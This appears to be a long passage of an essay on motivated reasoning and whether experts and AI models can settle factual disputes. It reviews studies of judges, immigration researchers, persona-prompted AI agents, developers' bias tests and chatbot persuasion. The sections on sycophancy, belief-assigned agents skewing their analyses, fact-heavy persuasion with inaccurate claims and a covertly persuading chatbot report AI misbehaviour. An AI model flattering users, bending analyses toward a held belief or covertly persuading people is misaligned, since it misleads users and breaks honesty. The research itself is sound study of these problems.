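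Statistics about wrongful convictions had contradictory effects. In the third experiment, people who read that 4.1% of murder convictions were mistaken became less supportive of the death penalty. The fourth experiment had more participants and tested two lower error rates as well as 4.1%. This time, support rose with the error rate. Among people who did not favor retribution, estimated support was 60% with no information and 75% at the highest rate. Watamura and colleagues suggest that supporters felt pressured and resisted, much as in the original backfire effect, but this would not explain why supporters did not resist in the third experiment. A coding mistake is also possible, since Watamura and colleagues interpret negative coefficients in the fourth experiment as more support when discussing error rates but as less support when discussing empathy toward criminals.

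A story may convey the point better than a percentage. In an American study by Robert Norris and Kevin Mullinix, the source of the story in the Japanese experiment, accounts of individual cases changed opinion more effectively than facts or statistics, according to the University of Kansas' *Public opinion on wrongful convictions swayed by entertainment series, study finds* (2019). But a reader who changes position because of one man's story has not necessarily learned how often such cases happen. The story may persuade through sympathy, and a story about a murder victim might shift opinion just as well in the other direction.

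These studies support a weaker claim than Marshall's. Facts move some supporters of the death penalty a little, and facts about innocence probably move them more than facts about deterrence. One reason may be that only half of American supporters in Pew's 2026 survey say the death penalty deters serious crime, so an essay that disputes deterrence gives the other half little reason to change their minds. Even if the essay convinced every supporter who believes in deterrence, and one in five of them then turned against the death penalty, support would fall by only a tenth. It may be easier to change factual beliefs with moral arguments, since Liu and Ditto changed people's beliefs about deterrence with a purely moral essay.

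### Facts that do not threaten a group

Kahan and his collaborators think communicators should present a contested fact in a way that fits the values of the group that resists it. Their main evidence is the geoengineering experiment, in which reading about a technological remedy reduced disagreement over climate science.

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay reported a similar result in 2014. When they described a free-market remedy for climate change, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise, compared with 22% when they described government regulation as the remedy. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. The experiment was small, so the 33-point difference is probably larger than the true effect, but the effect was in the same direction as in the geoengineering study.

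Another approach is to make people feel secure before they read an unwelcome fact, usually by asking them to write about a value important to them. Nyhan and Reifler tested this in three experiments, published in 2019, and found that it did not reliably make people more willing to accept such facts. Showing them the data as a graph worked better. This agrees with the study of prayer rooms in Germany, where putting percentages into the table removed much of the bias. Nyhan and Reifler's results suggest that threats to identity are not the main obstacle, because if they were, reassurance should have helped more than a graph.

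The effect of a correction can also depend on who delivers it. Adam Berinsky ran experiments on the false rumor that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels" to decide which elderly patients deserved treatment. A correction was most effective when it came from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the law. Van der Linden and colleagues also recommend sending corrections through people the audience trusts, including religious and community leaders. Listeners may respond to such messengers because they make the fact safe for someone like them to believe, or because a statement against the speaker's own interest is better evidence, but the advice for communicators is the same either way.

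Nyhan thinks it would be better still to keep false claims from becoming attached to group identities, and to reduce how often politicians and the media repeat them. This would mean trying to change what those who inform the public say, instead of giving the public more information. The evidence that corrections fade makes his conclusion plausible, but this approach is much harder to test than a fact-check, and politicians who gain from a false claim have little reason to cooperate.

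Even a presentation that convinces people of the facts may leave some of their policy positions unchanged. The geoengineering experiment measured how people judged the science, not which policies they supported. A man who comes to accept that the climate is warming because he admires the engineers who could cool it may now support research into cooling the planet, but still oppose limits on emissions as firmly as he did when he thought the warming was a hoax.

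## Do experts and AI models escape the influence of values?

Journalists and fact-checkers usually rely on experts to correct false beliefs, and many people now ask an AI model. But experts have political views, and AI models learn from text written by people who have them too. If values also shape the factual answers that experts and models give, a correction may just replace one side's belief with the other's.

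### Judges, lawyers and law students

About three quarters of Americans think that judges' political views influence their decisions. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether this is true in an experiment with 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants applied a law in each of two invented cases. In one, they decided whether defendants who had left water containers in the desert had littered. Some participants read that the water was for people crossing the border illegally, and others that it was for workers building a border fence. In the other case, they decided whether a police officer had broken a law on disclosure by alerting a family-counseling center, which was pro-choice in one version and pro-life in the other.

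These details should not affect what the laws mean, but they affected how the public applied them. In the disclosure case, Kahan and his co-authors found that when the center was pro-choice, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians said the officer had broken the law. When the center was pro-life, 60% of egalitarian individualists said so, and the gap between the two groups widened. The public divided more sharply over the littering case. Law students showed almost as much cultural bias as the public, but judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary with their values.

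The judges had strong and differing political views, and they divided along cultural lines over the risks of climate change and of legalizing marijuana, much as the public did. Whatever kept their values from affecting their answers to the legal problems evidently did not do so on questions outside the law.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to professional judgment, a trained ability to notice what matters in a case. Chess masters recognize strong positions without working through every move, and experienced doctors recognize which diseases the symptoms suggest. On this view, lawyers and judges learn to recognize types of legal dispute, which the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". This ability draws their attention to the features that should decide the case and away from those that make it politically exciting.

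The experiment supports this explanation but leaves others open. People who cannot set their politics aside may be less likely to become judges, and researchers cannot rule this out by randomly assigning people to spend 20 years as a judge. The study could also have missed a modest bias, because only about 32 judges with each cultural outlook read each version if the four outlooks were equally common. Finally, both problems concerned the meaning of a law, on which judges have shared rules to follow, so the results are little help in predicting how a judge would assess conflicting evidence on whether executions deter murder.

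### Researchers with opposing views on immigration

Some experiments suggest that scientists judge research partly by its conclusion. In a classic study by Abramowitz and colleagues, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. One version reported that the activists had greater well-being than other students, and another reported the opposite. Left-leaning reviewers rated the first version more highly. A more recent experiment with Norwegian researchers, on relations between majorities and minorities, had a similar result. But as with the death penalty studies of 1979, reviewers who found a conclusion implausible had an honest reason to doubt the research.

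In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used data from an earlier project in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, analyzed the same international surveys. Each team estimated whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. Before the analysis, the researchers had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau report in City Journal that half wanted looser laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

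The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. On average, anti-immigration teams found that immigration slightly reduces support for welfare, and pro-immigration teams found that it slightly increases it. Statistically significant negative effects made up 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, and significant positive effects made up 3.7%. For pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%.

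The difference between the average estimates was only 0.033 in the raw data. It rose to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. A difference of that size would move a team from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. About two thirds of the adjusted difference came from five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by the number arriving each year. Other researchers in the project, who had not seen the results, rated the methods of both pro- and anti-immigration teams below those of moderate teams.

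The earlier project concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say it reached this conclusion because it compared teams that had made similar choices. If ideology affects results by influencing those choices, such a comparison hides the effect, just as comparing only people of the same weight would hide any harm a diet does by making people heavier.

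Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They reproduced the numbers, but found that the result depended on how Borjas and Breznau had coded academic disciplines. Four teams, with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis, had effectively dropped out of the analysis because each was the only team in its category and had no other team to be compared with. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in all 84 models they estimated except Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

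In a reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. In a longer version of the abstract, they note that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found none robust, and they suggest that the checking may itself be biased. Even if it is, Auspurg and Brüderl could still be right about this study.

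Borjas and Breznau had also tested 883 models, and ideology had an effect in 88% of them, though by a lenient standard of significance. Each side chose which models to include, so neither percentage is an impartial measure of how robust the finding is. The raw difference was small, only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the result changes with a disputed decision about four other teams. This is weak evidence that ideology affected the estimates, but a sample this small cannot show that it had no effect.

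It isn't even clear which result each side would have wanted. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favor immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programs.

### AI agents that analyze the same data

Researchers can run a better version of this experiment with AI models, because they can assign a belief to a model. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can also use tools, for instance to write and run code. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had agents analyze the same immigration surveys. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration, based on a real position in the research. The researchers required every agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent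 tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

Pro-immigration AI agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. The average difference between the two groups was 0.020, or 72% of the difference that Miao and colleagues calculate for human teams. The percentage depends on the disputed human data, but the 0.020 figure does not. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with GPT-5.4. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers and whether gut bacteria affect body weight.

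In one test, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that any link with attitudes to welfare was due to chance. The two groups of agents still reported different results, although the gap shrank to 0.008. As in Thaler's experiment with messages from True News and Fake News, the evidence contained no real signal that could explain the disagreement.

The records of the agents' work show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Both sides found, for example, that a simple model linked immigration with lower support for welfare. An anti-immigration agent accepted this result, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The gap between the two sides' results widened over the ten rounds, and again when the agents chose which model to report. This resembles Kunda's account of motivated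 reasoning, in which each step looks reasonable but the search is biased.

It was also hard to detect from the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with advanced statistical training judged 40 of them, and a majority approved 31.

AI agents, some assigned opposing beliefs and others assigned none, produced 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data, and 71% of these gave a negative estimate. Miao and colleagues propose using such a collection to check how unusual a published result is. In their comparison, 13.5% of the human teams' estimates were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses. This could mean that researchers on both sides had reported their more striking results. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried, so some may have looked extreme only because people and agents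 work differently.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on four models run 4,946 analyses of three questions, including whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Whether agents read that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference to how often they supported it. Instructions to look for supporting results made a much larger difference. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents given the strongest version of these instructions than among those who had read that the hypothesis was implausible.

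The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which gave even a slight preference many chances to affect the result. They also used questions on which researchers already held well-known opposing positions that an agent could adopt. Both teams ran some agents without an assigned point of view, but neither set out to test whether a model favors one political side's conclusions by default.

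### Models with and without a political persona

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested models without assigning them an identity. They repeated four American studies from 2013 to 2016 that asked people about policies and technologies such as oil drilling, tax cuts and fracking. The original researchers encouraged some participants to think as partisans, for example by stressing how divided the parties were, and encouraged others to be evenhanded. Pate and colleagues gave the same material to ten models from five developers, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

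The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared how support for each policy changed across versions of the material. The highest rank correlation between a model and the human participants in any study was 0.53, and most were much lower. Many models also refused to give opinions. Only three answered often enough to be included in the main analysis of all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was included in none.

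This is evidence that models don't automatically copy human motivated reasoning, but not that they are unbiased. A reminder of party loyalty should have little effect on a model with no party. Most of the questions were about support for a policy, so a model could have given the same slanted factual answers in every version without affecting the result. The models were also small or older, well behind the best available by the end of 2026.

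A 2025 study by Dash and colleagues, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, found quite a different result. They told eight models to adopt personas, including political ones, then asked them to judge news headlines and read a table about gun control like Kahan's. With a persona, the models were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the gun table correctly when the correct answer suited the persona's politics. Instructions meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

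However, giving a model a persona does not always reproduce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues repeated one of their four studies with personas that matched the original participants' age, race, party, ideology and other characteristics. The answers changed but still did not resemble the human results. This may be because the study concerned fracking and carbon nanotubes, and few people have a clear idea of what a typical Republican thinks about nanotubes. Models' training data includes a great deal about what Republicans and Democrats think of gun control, so they can more easily imitate a partisan on that subject.

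Imitation can make a model reason badly even when no belief is at stake. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that a model scored on average 33% lower on reasoning tests when it adopted the persona of a physically disabled person than when it adopted that of an able-bodied person. The model was acting out a demeaning stereotype, since wrong answers to those questions would not defend any group. A model that misreads a gun control table when told to answer as a "conservative" may likewise be imitating a stereotype.

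### Exaggerated partisans

In June 2026, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, reported how personas affect a model's response to persuasive messages. They tested six small models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine and passages from news articles. Half of the messages contained slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. The models answered as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user, on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). These are the estimated averages for the two political personas:

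| Message | Left-leaning persona | Right-leaning persona |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without persuasion techniques | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with persuasion techniques | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News passages without persuasion techniques | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News passages with persuasion techniques | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The two personas gave almost the same ratings to plain tweets but differed by about a point on tweets that used persuasion techniques. For news, the difference grew from about a quarter of a point on plain items to half a point on persuasive ones. When playing a "typical" user, the models rated persuasive tweets 0.8 points lower than plain ones.

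The experiment does not show that slogans and name-calling polarize the models, because it did not add these techniques to otherwise identical messages. Tweets that use loaded language probably also make different claims from tweets that don't, and the personas may have been responding to the claims. The ratings also measure endorsement rather than belief that a message is true. No real left- or right-leaning users rated the messages, so the study cannot show whether the models exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

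In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that a language model given only a demographic label tends to answer as outsiders imagine the group, not as its members do. When they instead gave models long life stories in the form of interviews, the answers came much closer to those of real Democrats and Republicans.

Personas also change the political opinions that models express. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200,000 invented personas and a questionnaire of 62 political statements. Larger models expressed a wider range of views than smaller ones. Adding an explicit right-wing authoritarian label to the personas moved every model in that direction. A left-wing libertarian label had less consistent effects, and it moved three of the four smallest models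 to the right on economic questions.

This matters to anyone who uses models to simulate voters or to argue for a side. It is much weaker evidence of how models answer ordinary questions, because a model that can imitate both sides may still answer accurately when nobody asks it to play a part.

### How values could affect a model's ordinary answers

A model could also give politically slanted factual answers without being assigned a persona. The slant could come from the text it learned from, from later training on human approval, or from adjusting its answers to the user's apparent politics. Bernardelle and colleagues note that researchers have linked models' political leanings to both the text and the later training, but have found it hard to measure how much each contributes.

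The easiest way to test how text affects a model is to train it on more text. In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues further trained small language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' political answers moved toward the politics of the new text. Their factual judgments changed too. Models trained on one side's text became better at detecting misinformation from the other side's media than from the side whose text they were trained on. These changes can be explained without a motive. The models were like Levy's conservative, who hears mostly from allies and responds reasonably to what they say.

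After learning from text, a chatbot is usually trained further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to give the kind they prefer. If the raters favor one side's claims, the model will too. Kang and colleagues cite several studies which found that this training pushes models toward a single voice that is often liberal, professional and cautious. One of them, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), found that models trained on human feedback gave opinions closer to those of liberal and well-educated Americans than models without it did. These studies do not show that the models' factual answers were wrong, since a liberal opinion about abortion, for example, is not a factual error.

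Training on approval can also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. In a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, models gave more liberal answers to users who described themselves as liberal, and more conservative answers to conservatives. A year later, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so training on those preferences would reward sycophancy. Models' factual accuracy also fell, by up to 27% in one case, when the user suggested a wrong answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

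Sycophancy could do more to prolong political disputes than a fixed slant. Conservatives may notice if a model leans left with everyone, and discount what it says. But if the model leans toward each user's views, both sides will find it fair and become more confident in opposite beliefs. Users would have trouble detecting this because they see only their own conversations.

### Developers' tests of political bias

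In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan. Another AI model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including presenting only one side, expressing political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. The GPT-5 models stayed close to neutral on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias, but most of the questions people ask ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics.

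Anthropic published a different test the following month. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their politics, such as requests to argue for and against the same policy. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was evenhanded on 94% of the pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

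Each company designed its own test, chose the topics and used one of its own models as the grader. A grader with the same slant as the model it grades may not detect that slant. Anthropic reduced this problem by publishing its questions and method, and by comparing the grades with those from a competitor's model. But models from different developers are trained on much of the same text, so they could also miss the same slants.

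A more basic limitation is that these tests mainly measure whether a model treats the two sides alike, not whether its factual answers are correct. A balanced answer about whether executions deter crime is also accurate, because research has not settled the question. But a model could also score higher for evenhandedness by giving equal weight to both sides on whether humans are the main cause of recent warming, even though that answer would be wrong.

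Training for accuracy can also change a model's apparent politics. In 2024, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score other models' answers during training, to prefer true statements to false ones. The reward models then tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. This bias was strong on climate and labor unions but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. The datasets of true statements may have had an unnoticed slant, or left-leaning statements may more often resemble the kind of writing in which true statements appear. Many of the political statements were about what the government should do, so the truth of the left's factual claims could not fully explain the result.

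A better test of factual bias would borrow from the German study by Stolp and colleagues and compare a model's errors on established facts that suit the left with its errors on equally difficult facts that suit the right. To measure sycophancy, researchers could repeat each question, changing only the user's stated party. The test would have to leave out questions like deterrence, since they have no correct answer to score the model against.

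## Do people accept contested facts from an AI?

Even a perfectly accurate AI model could settle a factual dispute only if people on both sides believed it. In the scientific consensus experiment, participants accepted a scientist as an expert mainly when his conclusion suited their values, and people might judge a chatbot the same way. But a chatbot has no official party affiliation, and it can respond immediately to whatever evidence a person brings up.

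Experiments on this question have measured factual beliefs, policy opinions or moral judgments. The distinction matters because people who accept a correction often keep the opinion that seemed to depend on the mistake.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short factual claim, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes on average, in which the model argued against the theory and addressed the evidence they had given. A control group talked with the model about something else.

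Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Two months later, average belief among those who had discussed their theory had not risen detectably. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

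Those figures are as first published. In 2026 the journal Science issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had found that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, so the errors probably don't threaten the main finding.

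Many conspiracy theories have little to do with current politics, but some concern contested facts. The conversations lowered belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by 10.6 points and in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8 points. Later studies report reductions in election denial (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, *Dialogues on Democracy*) and in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

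The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Identity protection would predict this, but people may also have good reason to give up a belief more slowly when it supports many of their others.

### Evidence, tone or a neutral machine?

A conversation with an AI combines evidence with patience, politeness and an appearance of neutrality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time to see which ones mattered. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants:

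| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants told that the exchange was a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. In that version the model still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking people to think about the victims of September 11. The model's assertion alone evidently wasn't enough to convince many people. The other features may have small effects that the experiment missed, because it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

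The table also gives some reason to think the answers were sincere. If participants had lowered their ratings to please the researchers, those who knew the aim beforehand should have lowered them more, but they lowered them slightly less. This is weak evidence, since the other participants could probably guess the aim once the AI began arguing.

In a second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 points after a single message that addressed the person's own reasons. It fell by 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. People therefore don't need a long exchange to change their minds, although it may help.

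The second experiment also bears on the incentive argument, which says that people hold on to false beliefs because their friends share them. Participants reported how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory. Someone whose friends all agreed would lower their belief by an estimated 6.5 points less than someone with no friends who agreed, but the true difference could be from 19 points less to 6 points more. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points. However, participants changed their answers in private, and the experiment did not test whether they would admit the change to their friends.

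Costello and colleagues think these results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of motivated reasoning. But the results don't show that the participants were unbiased.

 

Average belief in the first experiment fell only from 80.5 to 69.6, so the typical participant still thought the theory was probably true. Politically motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, can also include giving unwelcome evidence some weight, but too little. To detect that, the researchers would have had to test how much the same people changed their beliefs in response to equally good evidence that they welcomed.

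### Does it help that the speaker is a machine?

People who distrust human fact-checkers might accept a correction from a machine. Moon and Kahlor (2025) proposed non-human fact-checkers as a way to reduce bias, and there is some evidence for the idea. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which partisan Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they came from an AI. It also cites a study in which corrections about COVID-19 triggered less motivated reasoning when people thought an AI had written them instead of human experts. In experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more willing to hear the other side of a political argument when they thought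 it came from an AI.

But people can think a source is fair, or be willing to listen to it, without believing it. Studies that measured changes in belief have found no advantage for AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Beliefs fell by about the same amount in both groups. However, "expert" was ambiguous: in later comments, 45% of the people in that group clearly took the speaker for a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

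Ballot and colleagues expected an AI to be more persuasive than a person about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which matter more to people personally than the Kennedy assassination, the most common subject in the 2024 experiments. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, such as a journalist, but both groups talked to a model with the same instructions. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and by 13.8 points with the human label. Participants also rated the model as less neutral when it was labeled an AI.

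The size of that difference is uncertain, because Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and suspicious people may be harder to persuade. The researchers suggest that people are warier of machines when health is at stake, or have become warier of chatbots in general since the earlier studies. Labeling policy messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages changed opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert.

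### Opinions about policy

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions about policy, so they cannot show directly whether people accepted the facts they heard. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of a particular position, using one of several strategies.

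The best strategy, giving people many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, or arguing for a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. This counts somewhat against Kahan's advice to fit a message to its audience's values, although Kahan was mainly concerned with beliefs about facts. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point. Argyle (2025) likewise found that customized messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one.

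Accurate statistics barely changed anyone's position in the immigration studies, perhaps because participants saw fewer claims than in these conversations. Across the strategies in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. If one corrected statistic has an effect that small, an ordinary survey experiment would miss it, while a conversation with 25 claims could move opinion by several points. The claims in these conversations also all supported one side, whereas a single accurate figure may not address most of a person's reasons for their position.

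The most persuasive conversations were often the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o used the fact-heavy strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The errors don't seem to have made the models persuasive, because telling a model to invent information did not help it persuade people. Accuracy may have dropped because a model that tries to produce as many supporting facts as possible runs short of true ones.

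In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. Opinions on ten British policy questions moved by 12.9 points after a conversation with an AI and by 8.3 points after one with an elite debater, even though the debaters had helped choose the questions and researched them in advance. The AI also did better than the canvassers. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

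Most of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted better over two months, possibly because people who learn that a piece of evidence is false have less reason to return to the old belief. But the studies used different people, models and topics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

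### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in most of these experiments had agreed to a conversation with a model that was trying to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to spend eight weeks using either an ordinary chatbot or one that covertly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Some users of the ordinary chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

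Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Many users may rarely have mentioned the policy, so this does not show that each covert argument was weak. But it suggests that a chatbot has little influence on political opinions when people mostly ask it about other things. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world.

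*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's political opinions when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. This is consistent with the finding that an informative model can reduce conspiracy beliefs. All of that model's information counted against one false claim, while a balanced answer about a policy may give people reasons to move in either direction.

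*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. People became less confident for up to 21 days when the AI argued against their opinions, but did not become more confident when it argued for them. If this holds generally, a chatbot that sycophantically agrees with everyone may polarize its users less than one might fear, though it could still keep them from hearing objections that would have made them less sure.

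### Moral judgments

A few studies have measured moral judgments directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants judged moral questions before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgments in a particular direction. Their judgments moved in that direction, and the change was still detectable two weeks later.

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed participants one of its answers before asking them to judge a similar dilemma. The advice influenced people's judgments whether it favored or opposed the sacrifice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have reached the same judgment without it.

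These results show that an AI can influence moral judgments, but not that it does so by correcting factual beliefs. Abortion also differs from the trolley problem because many people have held firm convictions about it for years and belong to groups that share them. None of the main experiments on AI persuasion centered on such a dispute. In a useful test, an AI would correct a mistaken factual belief about abortion, such as one about its health risks, and researchers would then measure both that belief and the person's view of whether abortion is wrong. The research on corrections suggests that the factual belief would change more than the moral view.

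### Suspicions of political bias

People may stop accepting facts from chatbots they come to see as partisan. Many Americans already think models lean left. In a 2025 study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, about 10,000 people compared different models' answers to political questions. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

Worry about AI in general does not divide the parties in the same way. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and Democrats alike said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. But people can be equally worried for different reasons, and a Republican may be more likely than a Democrat to distrust AI's answers about politics.

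In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether an AI is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from citizens overall. GPT-4.1 tried to correct one of these beliefs in a three-round conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the other party's sources. The strongest version of this warning also showed a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, either Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi.

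Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22% did with the strongest one.

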